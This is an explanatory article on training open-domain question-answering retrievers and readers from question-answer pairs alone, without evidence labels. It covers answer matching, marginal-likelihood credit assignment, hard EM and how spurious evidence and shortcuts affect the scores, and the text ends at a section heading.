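# Training retrieval-augmented question answering from answers alone, and the shortcuts it can teach

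## What does it mean to train on answers alone?

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a factual question from a large body of text, such as Wikipedia, without knowing in advance which page holds the answer. In the usual design, a retriever scores the passages in the corpus and returns the best few for a question, and a reader produces an answer from the question and those passages. *Retrieving and Reading* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) traces this design to DrQA, a 2017 system that answered questions from Wikipedia.

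Both components can learn from examples. The richest examples contain a question, its answer and the passages that support the answer, but far more contain only a question and an answer. Training on these pairs, without labels for the supporting passages, is called answer-only supervision. It avoids the expense of labeling passages and can work well, but it can also let a system get answers right for bad reasons.

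### One question from start to finish

The question "What state does Sang-Wook Cheong work as a materials scientist?" comes from HotpotQA, a dataset of 112,779 examples. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built it by showing crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asking them to write questions that need both. Most of the questions are multi-hop, meaning that answering them requires connecting facts from two or more passages. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on.

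*Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation* (Zhao, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) uses the Cheong question as its running example. Its corpus is the opening passage of every Wikipedia page, 5.23 million in all. The retriever should easily find the page on Cheong, which repeats his name and the words "materials scientist". That passage places him at Rutgers University but does not name a state. The next passage must be about Rutgers, a word that isn't in the question, so a multi-step retriever appends the first passage to the question and searches again with the longer query. It can then find the page on Rutgers University, which places it in New Jersey. The reader takes the question and both passages and extracts the words "New Jersey".

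Those two passages are the gold evidence, which the annotation marks as supporting the answer. Another page, History of Rutgers University, also puts the campuses in New Jersey. A system would be correct to go from Cheong to that page, but the annotation leaves it out. Spurious evidence is text that contains the right answer but does not support it, such as a passage unrelated to Cheong about something "named after a lawn ornament store in Wayne, New Jersey". A reader that saw only this passage and answered "New Jersey" would still be scored as fully correct.

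Retrievers come in two main types. Sparse retrievers score passages by counting words. Under TF-IDF, a word shared by the question and the passage adds more to the score when it occurs often in the passage and in few passages across the corpus, so "Cheong" adds much more than "state". BM25 also makes each repetition of a word add less than the one before, and it adjusts for passage length so that long passages gain no advantage from length alone. Neither method needs labelled passages. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) still uses BM25 to search for the answers to multi-hop questions.

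Dense retrieval compares learned representations instead. In the version that Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, made standard, one neural network E_Q turns the question q into a vector of 768 numbers, a second network E_P does the same for each passage p, and the score is their dot product:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Their example is a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage says "villain". Word counting struggles to match the two phrases, whereas a dense retriever can place them close together. But the retriever has to learn this from questions paired with good passages, so training it requires a source of those passages.

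### Who labels the passages

With gold evidence, people label which passages are good evidence. With answer matching, a program labels any passage that contains the answer string as good evidence. Latent-variable training labels no passages. It treats the choice of passage as an unknown (a latent variable) and adjusts the retriever according to how well the reader then does on the answer. Answer matching and latent-variable training both need only questions and answers, so both count as answer-only supervision. Many systems, including Zhao and colleagues' DistDR, combine the two.

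One reason to train without gold evidence is that collecting it takes a lot of annotation time. For *Natural Questions* (2019), Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues had annotators match real Google queries to a Wikipedia page, marking a long answer (usually a paragraph with all the necessary information) and a short answer inside it. Each item took about 80 seconds on average, or some 6,800 hours for the 307,373 training examples, and about half of all the examples had no long answer. Marking the evidence for a multi-hop chain takes more work than marking a single paragraph.

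Evidence labels are also tied to the corpus that people labelled. Zhao and colleagues point out that labels on Wikipedia don't help with medical records. Labels don't even transfer reliably between versions of Wikipedia. When Karpukhin and colleagues tried to match the labelled passages of Natural Questions to their own version, which they had split into 100-word blocks, failed matches reduced the retriever's training set from 79,168 questions to 58,880.

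The labels are also incomplete. Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave each question in a sample to 25 annotators. For a question about what a light bulb's filament is made of, the annotators chose seven different passages on the same page, all discussing tungsten. That was the extreme case; the most popular choice for each question accounted for 83% of the long answers given. But the annotators saw only one page per question, and the alternative evidence for Cheong is on a different page. The 83% figure therefore doesn't show how much evidence of that kind a whole corpus holds.

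### Labels made by matching strings

Answer matching comes from relation extraction, the task of pulling facts such as "Richmond is in Virginia" out of text. In the 2000s this depended on sentences that people had labelled by hand, and the standard collection had roughly 17,000 relation instances. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, replaced the hand labels with 1.8 million facts from Freebase, an online database. They looked for Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact and trained a classifier on the assumption that such sentences might express the fact. The classifier can learn a pattern from "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" that also applies to Vienna and Austria. A sentence about how the Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France also contains a matching pair, Nantes and France, but it is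 nearly useless for learning where Nantes is.

The system extracted 10,000 facts at 67.6% precision. It could tolerate bad cues partly because it pooled features from every sentence that contained a given pair of names, so good sentences could outweigh bad ones. Question answering has less of this protection. In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) expected most facts to appear only once in Wikipedia. In that case, a question may contribute only a single bad passage to training.

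TriviaQA consists of about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts, with documents that Joshi and colleagues later gathered from web searches and Wikipedia. They kept the documents that contained the answer string and assumed that these answered the question. When a human annotator checked, the assumption held for 79.7% of the questions with Wikipedia documents and 75.4% of those with web documents. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. A sentence that calls *The Guns of Navarone* a 1961 war film and names its director contains the right title and year but doesn't mention the campaign.

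In the same year Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, needed training passages for DrQA's reader and had three datasets with only questions and answers. Their procedure for each question was as follows:

1. Run the TF-IDF retriever on the question and take the top five Wikipedia articles.
2. Discard every paragraph without the exact answer string, and every paragraph shorter than 25 or longer than 1,500 characters.
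3. If the question contains named entities, discard the paragraphs that do not mention them.
4. Around each occurrence of the answer, count the single words and word pairs that a 20-token window shares with the question, and keep up to five paragraphs with the highest overlap.
5. If no paragraph has any overlap, drop the question.

The answer string matters at step 2. Nearly everything else in the procedure selects for similarity to the question's wording, so the paragraphs that remain are mostly ones where the answer appears close to words from the question. The labels therefore reflect keyword overlap before the reader's training begins.

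A drawback is that these steps remove both passages for the Cheong question. The Rutgers passage contains "New Jersey" but does not mention Cheong, so step 3 removes it. The passage on Cheong, as Zhao and colleagues quote it, lacks "New Jersey", so step 2 removes it. A paragraph would need both the name and the state to pass, and even then it would mention where he works only by chance.

Chen and colleagues were not trying to answer multi-hop questions, and the labels helped on their own datasets. Fine-tuning on the matched passages raised the share of exactly right answers from 19.7% to 25.7% on CuratedTREC, from 11.8% to 19.5% on WebQuestions and from 24.5% to 34.3% on WikiMovies, compared with training only on SQuAD, a dataset that comes with its paragraphs. But after filtering, the 96,185 WikiMovies questions yielded only 36,301 training examples.

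The practice carried over to dense retrievers. Where a dataset had no evidence labels, Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer, and dropped the question if none of the top 100 did. So word matching chose the training examples for a retriever designed to go beyond it. Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2020), in *Relevance-guided Supervision for OpenQA with ColBERT*, object that this method reflects BM25's "naive term-matching biases". The dense retriever can evidently still outperform BM25, since on TriviaQA its top 20 passages contained the answer for 79.4% of test questions, against 66.9% for BM25. However, this comparison also relies on matching answer strings.

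### What the scores count

Exact match counts an answer as right if it is identical to a reference answer after minor normalization. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If the reference is "New Jersey", the prediction "Rutgers, New Jersey" has an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.8. "New York", the wrong state, still has an F1 of 0.5.

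Exact match can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently from the reference. Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked 25 annotators where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle and got 11 distinct correct answers, from "lungs" to a full anatomical description. Some benchmarks reduce this problem by listing accepted variants of each answer, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) scores answers this way.

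Answer recall measures retrieval without evidence labels. It is the share of questions for which the answer string appears somewhere in the retrieved passages, which Karpukhin and colleagues call top-k accuracy. It has the same weakness as answer matching, since the passage about the lawn ornament store in Wayne counts as a success. Evidence coverage is the share of the required supporting passages that the system retrieved, and computing it requires gold evidence.

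Retrieved passages can contain the answer without containing all the evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues ran plain TF-IDF on HotpotQA's bridge questions, in which one passage supplies the name that leads to the other. The top ten pairs of passages contained the answer string for 60.7% of the questions, but both gold passages for only 35.8%. So for at least about a quarter of the questions, the answer was present without the full annotated evidence. TF-IDF did find one of the two gold passages 90.8% of the time, usually the one that shares words with the question.

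Gold evidence is noisy too, because people agree less about which sentences support an answer than about the answer itself. Yang and colleagues proposed joint scores that give full credit only when both the answer and the supporting sentences are right. Given the two gold paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, their baseline model got 45.5% of the answers exactly right, but only 12.0% of answers and supporting sentences together. A crowd worker, compared with other crowd workers, matched on both only 52.3% of the time, so the model's low joint score may partly reflect disagreement about the evidence.

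### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that earns the training reward without the reasoning that the question's author intended. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from HotpotQA, a question that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The reader is supposed to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, and then look for his novel. But the supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can answer correctly from that phrase without connecting Vonnegut to *Armageddon in Retrospect*. This is disconnected reasoning, which means handling the facts of a multi-hop question separately, without using one to select another.

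A reward computed from the answer alone favours a shortcut when the shortcut reaches the right answer more often than working through every step does. Suppose a question takes k steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Working through all the steps then succeeds with probability at most p^k. If the model can get the last step right without the earlier ones with probability r, jumping straight to it can succeed with probability r, however long the chain. With p = 0.8 and three steps, the full route succeeds at most 51% of the time, so a jump that works 60% of the time is rewarded more often.

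Trivedi and colleagues built their dataset, MuSiQue, to push r below p^k. They composed about 25,000 questions of two to four hops from simpler ones, and removed pairs in which a trained model could answer the second question with the first answer masked. According to *ConRAG* (2026), each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including one supporting paragraph per hop and hard distractors. HotpotQA is also still used, for instance in *KGCaRe* (2026), so results on multi-hop questions come from datasets that differ considerably in how well they resist shortcuts.

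It helps to ask separately whether the answer is right, whether the system found the right evidence, and whether the answer depended on that evidence. Exact match and F1 measure the first, and evidence coverage measures the second, as far as the labels are complete. Zhao and colleagues report a case in which DistDR gave the right answer without finding the right evidence. Asked for the New York county where a Zimbabwean school has its sister school, it correctly answered Nassau County, but the pages it retrieved were about the University of Zimbabwe and an unrelated high school that happened to be in that county.

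Neither kind of score measures whether the answer depended on the evidence. A language model may already have the fact that Rutgers is in New Jersey in its parametric memory, meaning the facts stored in its weights. It could then receive both gold passages about Cheong and answer "New Jersey" without using the second one. The answer would be right and the evidence coverage complete. Testing faithfulness, which is whether the answer actually depended on the stated evidence, requires an intervention, such as putting a different state into the Rutgers passage and checking whether the answer changes to match.

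## How does an answer teach a model which passages to pick?

Latent-variable training has to use a single probability, the one the system assigned to the right answer, to compute a separate correction for each retrieved passage. It can do this because the reader assigns the right answer a higher probability with some passages than with others.

### What one training step does to a passage

Let q be the question, a the correct answer and z a passage. The retriever gives each passage a score f(q, z), and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

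p(z|q) = exp f(q, z) / Σ_z′ exp f(q, z′)

The reader, given the question and one passage, assigns the correct answer a probability p(a|q, z). Averaging this over the passages, with the retriever's probabilities as weights, gives the probability that the whole system produces the correct answer:

p(a|q) = Σ_z p(z|q) p(a|q, z)

This is the marginal likelihood. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a retriever and a reader together by increasing its logarithm, and they derived what each training step does to a passage's score. Differentiating with respect to the score of one passage z gives

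∂ log p(a|q) / ∂f(q, z) = [1 / p(a|q)] Σ_z′ p(a|q, z′) ∂p(z′|q) / ∂f(q, z)

Raising the score of z raises its own probability and lowers everyone else's, since the total must stay at one. For a softmax, the derivative of p(z′|q) is p(z|q)(1 − p(z|q)) when z′ is z itself, and −p(z′|q) p(z|q) when it is any other passage. Putting these in and collecting terms leaves

∂ log p(a|q) / ∂f(q, z) = p(z|q) p(a|q, z) / p(a|q) − p(z|q)

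By Bayes' rule, the first term is the passage's posterior, p(z|q, a), which is its probability once the answer is known. The second term is its prior, the probability the retriever gives it without seeing the answer. The push on each passage's score is therefore its posterior minus its prior. This is positive exactly when p(a|q, z) is greater than p(a|q), meaning that the reader gives the answer a higher probability with this passage than it does on average.

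An example from Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, makes this concrete. The question is how many districts Alabama has, and the answer is seven. One Wikipedia passage describes the state's seven congressional districts. Another lists Alabama among seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. Suppose that the retriever returns both, but ranks a general passage about Alabama, without the number, above them. With invented probabilities, one training step looks like this:

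| Passage | Prior p(z\|q) | Reader p(a\|q, z) | Product | Posterior | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, no number | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| Seven districts | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.59 | +0.29 |
| Seven states that tax food | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.29 | +0.09 |

The products add up to p(a|q) = 0.41. The general passage loses, and the passage about districts gains the most, although nobody labelled it.

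The tax passage gains too, because its 0.6 is above the average of 0.41. It is spurious evidence, but a reader can get "seven" from it by picking a number near the word "Alabama". The formula uses only the probability the reader assigns to the answer, regardless of how the reader produced it.

If the reader stayed fixed, this would eventually correct itself. As retrieval probability moves to the districts passage, p(a|q) rises, and once it passes 0.6 the tax passage is below average and its score starts to fall. With retrieval probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, for instance, p(a|q) is 0.67. But the reader is trained on the same objective, and each passage counts toward its update in proportion to the passage's posterior. So 29% of the weight in this question's update goes to training the reader to produce "seven" from a sentence about food taxes. If that training raises the probability the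 reader gives the answer from the tax passage from 0.6 to 0.8, the objective no longer favours the districts passage.

Guu and colleagues show that if the reader produces the answer with certainty from one passage and never from any other, that passage's posterior is 1 and the update is identical to supervised training with that passage as the label. How close training comes to this ideal depends on how many other passages could yield the same answer.

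Running the reader on millions of passages for every question is impractical, so the sum covers only those that the retriever currently ranks highest (eight in REALM's pre-training, including one empty placeholder). Training does not directly raise the score of a supporting passage outside that group.

### When the passages make no difference

Now suppose the reader has the number of Alabama's districts in its parametric memory and gives "seven" a probability of 0.9 whichever passage it receives. Then p(a|q) is also 0.9. The posteriors equal the priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so every push is zero. The system answers correctly, but the retriever gets no signal from the question and keeps ranking the uninformative passage first.

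REALM's pre-training shows how much this can matter. Before training on any questions, Guu and colleagues trained the system to fill in words removed from ordinary sentences, treating the sentence as the question and the missing words as the answer. Many words are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, so no passage helps with them. When the researchers removed random words, the retriever's top five passages after pre-training contained the answer to 24.2% of the development questions in Natural Questions. When they removed only names and dates, which usually require outside knowledge, the figure was 38.5%. After training on the questions, the share of exactly right answers was 32.3% with random words and 38.2% with names and dates.

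They also added an empty passage, the null document ∅, to the retrieved list, so that it could absorb the credit when no retrieval was necessary. This gives a way to measure how much a passage contributes:

retrieval utility of z = log p(a|q, z) − log p(a|q, ∅)

A negative value means that the reader would do better with no passage. The passage could be irrelevant, or the reader could already have had the fact, and the value alone doesn't show which. The system can also answer from memory despite new evidence. When Guu and colleagues swapped in a newer version of Wikipedia, some of the system's predictions changed to match, but it named "Thatcher" as the British prime minister with both versions.

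The pushes also cancel when the reader does equally badly with every passage. An untrained retriever returns unrelated text, so the reader's probability for the answer is about equally low whichever passage it gets, and again the posteriors equal the priors. The reader also learns to ignore the passages, so even a good passage then makes little difference to its answer, and the retriever still gets no signal. Guu and colleagues call this a "vicious cycle". Marginal likelihood can improve a retriever only if it already finds something useful some of the time.

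### A way to start without labels

Lee and colleagues had already met this problem with ORQA (Open-Retrieval Question Answering), the system REALM builds on. They wanted to learn retrieval from questions and answers alone, with no word-counting retriever to narrow the search. The search covered all of Wikipedia, over 13 million blocks of text, each with more than 2,000 possible answer spans. ORQA discards a question if none of the blocks it retrieves contains the answer, and they expected that a randomly initialized retriever would lose nearly all the questions this way. The remaining matches would often be accidental, like the "seven" in the tax passage.

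Their solution was to train the retriever first on the inverse cloze task, which requires no questions. It reverses the ordinary cloze test, in which a missing word must be filled in from its context. The program picks a random sentence to serve as the question, treats the surrounding text as its evidence, and trains the retriever to pick out that text from among the other contexts in the same training batch. In their example, the sentence describes animals that are slower than horses but have the stamina to outrun predators. The right context is about zebras, but the sentence doesn't contain the word "zebra", so matching words is not enough to find it.

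Matching words is still useful, so in 10% of cases they left the sentence in its context to teach the retriever to do this too. Always removing the sentence lowered exact match on Natural Questions by almost 10 points, while never removing it lowered exact match by 6 points and gave results nearly identical to BM25's.

Sachan, Patwary and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering*, later measured how much the inverse cloze task improves a retriever before it trains on any questions. When they used BERT, a general-purpose language model, directly as a retriever, its top 20 passages included one containing the answer for only 9.4% of the test questions in Natural Questions. After training on the inverse cloze task, the figure was 50.6%.

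ORQA then trains on the question-answer pairs. It encodes every block of Wikipedia once and keeps those vectors fixed, so training changes only the reader and the question encoder. The loss has two parts. The first raises the marginal likelihood of the answer over the top five blocks, counting every span that matches the answer string as correct. The second doesn't use the reader, and raises the total probability of the blocks in the top 5,000 that contain the answer string.

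This second part is answer matching written as a probability. It is equivalent to setting the reader's probability to 1 for a block that contains the string and 0 for a block that doesn't. In the Alabama example, the posteriors become 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the push on the tax passage is +0.20, more than twice what it was with the reader's own probabilities. The prior alone determines how credit is divided among the matching blocks. The inverse cloze task therefore not only gets training started but also determines which of the many passages containing "seven" receive most of the credit. With that start, fewer than 10% of the questions had to be discarded.

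Lee and colleagues compared ORQA with a system that had the same reader but used BM25 for retrieval. The scores are exact match on the test questions:

| Dataset | Did the question's writer know the answer? | BM25 | ORQA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | No | 17.7 | 36.4 | +18.7 |
| CuratedTREC | No | 21.3 | 30.1 | +8.8 |
| Natural Questions | No | 26.5 | 33.3 | +6.8 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 |
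| SQuAD | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |

Learned retrieval beat BM25 by up to 19 points on questions from people who wanted to know the answer, but BM25 was sufficient when the question writer already knew it. Lee and colleagues attribute this to wording: someone who knows the answer tends to put hints in the question. SQuAD's writers were also looking at the paragraph that contained the answer, so their questions share many words with the evidence.

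The explanation is plausible, but five datasets that differ in many other ways can't establish it. SQuAD's 100,000 questions come from only 536 documents, which alone makes it poor training data for retrieval, and Lee and colleagues advise against using it for this purpose. ORQA also represented each block with only 128 numbers. A year later, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, which used 768, found the answer string more often than BM25 did on TriviaQA. So BM25's advantage, at least on trivia questions, seems to have been partly due to a limitation of the learned retrievers of 2019.

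ORQA and the BM25 system succeeded on different questions. Asked how many senators each US state has, ORQA found a passage about the US Senate and answered "two", while the BM25 system found one about Georgia's state senate and answered 56. Asked for the publication date of *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down*, BM25 found the right book and ORQA found a different one in the series. ORQA's score can also overstate how well it finds evidence. Asked when Germany received a permanent seat on the council of the League of Nations, it correctly answered 1926, but the text that Lee and colleagues quote as its evidence is about Germany's admission to the League and doesn't mention a council seat.

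### Credit for every candidate, or only for the likeliest

The marginal likelihood gives some credit to every passage that makes the answer more likely than average. Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, argued that this is wrong when only one candidate is right. One of their examples is the question of which composer the pianist Clara Wieck married in 1840. The document mentions Robert Schumann six times, but only the fourth, which identifies him as her husband, answers the question.

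They begin by listing every "solution" that gives the correct answer. Depending on the task, a solution is a span of text, an equation or a database query. Call this set Z, and let P(z|x) be the model's probability for a solution z given the input x. Maximum marginal likelihood minimizes

J_MML = −log Σ_{z∈Z} P(z|x)

and hard EM minimizes

J_hard = −log max_{z∈Z} P(z|x)

EM stands for expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between estimating a hidden variable and updating the model to fit the estimate. In the hard version, the estimate is the single solution in Z to which the model currently assigns the highest probability, and the model trains on it as if it were a gold label. Marginal likelihood, by contrast, depends only on the total probability of the solutions in Z, so a model can score well even if it puts all of that probability on coincidences. It also trains the model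 on a sum over solutions, although the model has to choose one when it answers.

How much there is to choose from depends on the task:

| Dataset | Solutions per question, average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open) | 1.8 | 1 |
| TriviaQA (supplied documents) | 2.7 | 2 |
| NarrativeQA | 4.3 | 5 |
| TriviaQA (open) | 6.7 | 4 |
| DROP (numerical answers) | 8.2 | 3 |
| WikiSQL | 346.1 | 5 |

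DROP has questions that require arithmetic on numbers in a passage. One question asks how many yards longer one player's longest field goal was than another's, and the answer is 4. The right equation is 40 − 36, but the passage also contains 41 and 37, which also differ by 4.

Min and colleagues report gains of 2 to 10 points over earlier methods. On the open version of Natural Questions, hard EM raised exact match from 25.8 with marginal likelihood to 28.1, and on open TriviaQA from 47.4 to 50.9. On WikiSQL, where models turn questions into database queries, accuracy rose from 70.5 to 83.9. Noise also hurt hard EM less. When Min and colleagues loosened the matching rule on NarrativeQA, which raised the average number of candidates from 4.3 to 7.1, marginal likelihood lost about five points and hard EM lost less than one.

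Higher scores might only mean that the model reached more right answers through wrong solutions, so they also checked the solutions. The correct solution produced 98% of the correct answers in a sample from NarrativeQA and 92% in a sample from DROP. On WikiSQL, 88.5% of the queries that returned the right answer were identical to the annotated query, and some of the others were valid alternatives. These are good signs, but only about the reader model, because in the open-domain experiments TF-IDF and BM25 supplied the paragraphs and hard EM only had to choose among the mentions inside them.

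The same rule can also train a retriever, and the Alabama example shows both its appeal and its danger. Starting from the priors in the first table, the districts passage has the largest product, so hard EM treats it as the label. Its target probability is 1 and everything else's is 0, which pushes the tax passage down. But suppose that the retriever starts out differently, with a prior of 0.1 for the districts passage and 0.4 for the tax passage. The products are now 0.08 and 0.24, and hard EM picks the wrong one:

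| Pushes on the score | Districts passage | Tax passage |
|---|---|---|
| Good start, marginal likelihood | +0.29 | +0.09 |
| Good start, hard EM | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Bad start, marginal likelihood | +0.12 | +0.25 |
| Bad start, hard EM | −0.10 | +0.60 |

After a bad start, both marginal likelihood and hard EM favour the tax passage. Marginal likelihood still raises the districts passage's score, so the model can recover, but hard EM lowers it. The tax passage then has an even larger product at the next step, so hard EM chooses it again, and each repetition makes the early mistake harder to undo.

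To guard against this, Min and colleagues mixed the two objectives during training, in proportions that changed over time. On one of their datasets, hard EM alone scored 55.8 and the best mixture scored 58.1. On DROP, mixing hardly changed the score, which was 52.3 without it and between 51.7 and 52.8 with it.

Another drawback of hard EM is that it assumes only one passage is right. When a question has several good passages, it rewards one and lowers the scores of the others, as if they contained the answer by coincidence. This could happen to the page on the history of Rutgers, which supports the answer to the Cheong question but isn't in the annotation. DistDR faces the same risk because it also trains on the evidence to which its current model gives the highest probability.

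### Assigning credit when the reader sees all the passages

So far the reader has looked at one passage at a time, which makes it easy to tell how much each one helped. Readers answer better when they can combine passages, but then there is only one probability for the whole set, and it isn't obvious how much each passage contributed. Sachan, Patwary and colleagues found this trade-off. They started with a retriever whose top passage contained the answer for 48.4% of the test questions in Natural Questions. Further training on answers raised this to 54.5% when the reader took passages one at a time, but only to 51.1% when it took them together. The joint reader still gave better answers, with an exact match score of 49.2 in their main comparison, against 45.9 for the reader that took passages one at a time.

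Two methods from 2020 and 2021 tried to get both benefits. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, looked inside the reader. Theirs encodes each passage separately and then generates an answer while attending to all of them, and the attention scores measure how strongly each piece of input text influences the next computation. For every passage they averaged the scores over its words and over the reader's layers and attention heads, counting only the attention at the first word of the answer. A softmax turns these averages into a distribution G over the passages. The retriever, whose own distribution is S, then trains to imitate it by minimizing

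Σ_z G(z) [log G(z) − log S(z)]

Distillation trains a simpler model to copy the outputs of a stronger one. Here, training pushes each score in proportion to G(z) − S(z), the same form as before, but with the reader's attention in place of the posterior.

The method never checks whether a passage contains the answer string. This avoids errors like one Izacard and Grave describe, where answer matching accepts a sentence about Ada Lovelace's death in London as evidence that she was born there. The correct answer affects the scores only through the reader's earlier training, so the method relies on the reader having learned to attend to the relevant text.

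The main evidence came from a test of whether the reader's attention scores identified useful passages. With 100 passages from Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, the reader's exact match on Natural Questions was 48.2. Keeping only the retriever's top ten lowered it to 42.9, but keeping the ten with the highest attention scores lowered it only to 46.8. Attention was clearly picking out passages that this reader could use, though not necessarily ones that supported its answers.

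The second method, EMDR², returned to the marginal likelihood. Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, used the same reader in two ways at each training step. Given the top K passages z_1 to z_K, they maximized

log p(a|q, z_1, …, z_K) + log Σ_k SG[p(a|q, z_k)] p(z_k|q)

The first term trains the reader on all the passages together, as it will receive them in use. For the second term, the reader processes each passage separately to compute the probability of the answer given that passage. SG, for "stop gradient", makes training treat that probability as a constant, so the second term updates only the retriever. The retriever's update is again posterior minus prior, computed over the K passages.

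EMDR² reached an exact match of 52.5 on Natural Questions, against 49.6 for attention distillation with models of similar size. This comparison doesn't isolate the training signal, because EMDR² also had additional pre-training on sentences with missing names. In a separate test, the top 50 passages after training contained the answer string for 86.3% of the development questions, whether or not the retriever had first trained on labelled passages. Without that first stage, the figure had started at 66.4%, so a retriever evidently doesn't have to be very good at the start for training on answers to work.

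### Signals in use in 2025 and 2026

Many current systems don't train their retriever on answers. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that most search agents, which issue several queries before they answer, use off-the-shelf retrievers such as E5 and BGE that rank passages by similarity of meaning. Researchers have mostly trained the agent instead, often through reinforcement learning with a reward based on the final answer.

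Researchers who adapt a retriever still often use the probability of the correct answer as the training signal. Liu and colleagues list REPLUG, from 2024, and SCARLet, from 2025, among the methods that do this. The weighted sum at the centre of the marginal likelihood is also used to retrieve things other than evidence. *TDR* (2025), which retrieves worked examples to put in a prompt, multiplies each candidate's retrieval probability by a language model's probability of the correct output and adds up the products.

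These signals are harder to apply to search agents because the dataset has an answer only for the original question, not for the intermediate queries. An agent might first ask where Cheong works and then which state Rutgers is in. For each intermediate query, Agentic-R takes 20 candidate passages, gives the agent one at a time, and lets it continue searching until it answers the original question. A candidate scores 1 if the final answer is an exact match and 0 otherwise. A second language model also rates each candidate's relevance to the query from 0 to 100. The positive training example is the highest-rated passage among those that led to a correct answer, provided its rating is at least 60.

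The relevance rating is there because a correct final answer can be weak evidence about one passage retrieved mid-search. The agent may recover from a bad passage with its next query, or have the answer in memory. If it succeeds with all 20 candidates, they all score 1, just as equal reader probabilities gave the retriever no signal in the Alabama example. Only the relevance rating can then separate the candidates.

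The agent's average exact match across seven question-answering benchmarks was 45.0 with Agentic-R, 41.8 with REPLUG and 41.7 with plain E5. SCARLet, at 40.7, did worse than E5, which had no feedback from answers. Liu and colleagues also removed each signal in turn from an earlier round of training. The full method averaged 42.3 in that round, compared with 41.1 without answer correctness and 40.6 without the relevance rating. The relevance rating itself depends partly on the correct final answer. To help the rater, a language model first reads that answer along with the agent's search and infers, where it can, the correct answer to each intermediate query.

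## When does an answer determine its evidence?

An answer can identify its evidence only if wrong passages rarely contain it or lead to it. Suppose a retriever returns 100 candidate passages for a question, and three of them support the answer and contain it. Let c be the coincidence rate, meaning the share of the other 97 that contain the answer anyway. On average, answer matching then labels 3 + 97c passages as good evidence, and the share of correct labels is about

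3 / (3 + 97c)

The rates in this table are invented, to show how much the kind of answer matters:

| Answer | Coincidence rate | Matching passages that don't support it | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual name | 0.1% | 0.1 | 97% |
| A common number or place | 5% | 4.9 | 38% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 48.5 | 6% |

Passages seldom contain the "yes" or "no" that answers a question, so in the last row a match means that a reader would produce the right answer from the passage. A match multiplies the odds that a passage is supporting by 1/c, which is 1,000 for the unusual name, 20 for the common number and 2 for yes or no.

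Coincidences are probably more common among retrieved passages than in random text, because the retriever chooses passages on the question's topic. In *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021) checked by hand 20 training questions from Natural Questions for which at least one of the top three passages contained the answer. For 30% of the questions, the passages with the answer gave no evidence for it. One question asks who plays Skyler in the television series *Lab Rats: Elite Force*. The retrieved passages list Paris Berelc, the right answer, among the cast, but don't say which role she plays. Another asks who enforces the Pendleton Act of 1883. Only one of the three passages matches the full answer, and it says that the Act's author later chaired the United States Civil Service Commission but doesn't mention enforcement.

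The sample is only 20 questions, so six cases, if each is a question, are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 52%. Still, Joshi and colleagues found a similar rate, 20% to 25%, when they checked TriviaQA.

### Answers with only two values

Asai and colleagues point out that answer matching can't be used for classification, such as deciding whether a claim is true. Latent-variable training can still be used because it requires only the reader's probability for the right label. But even a reader that learns nothing from a passage gives that label a probability of about one half.

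The effect on training is large. Suppose the retriever gives all 100 passages equal probability, and the reader gives the answer probability 1 with each of the three supporting passages and probability c with each of the other 97. Under the posterior-minus-prior rule, each supporting passage gets a push of +0.31 when c is 0.1%, but only +0.009 when c is 50%.

Asai and colleagues' results on FaVIQ-Ambig, a set of claims to mark as supported or refuted, include correct labels of this accidental kind. They compared two models on 192 claims for which the models gave opposite labels and attended most to different passages. For 29% of these claims, both passages were irrelevant. One of the two labels must be correct each time, so about 56 claims got a correct label from a model that attended mostly to an irrelevant passage. For example, the dataset marks as supported the claim that Sylvia Fricker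 was the original singer of "Always on My Mind". The model that agreed attended mostly to a passage about an album by a different singer, Sylvia Syms. The 29% isn't an estimate for claims in general, because the researchers looked only at disagreements, and a model can also use passages other than the one it attends to most.

### What many weak signals can teach

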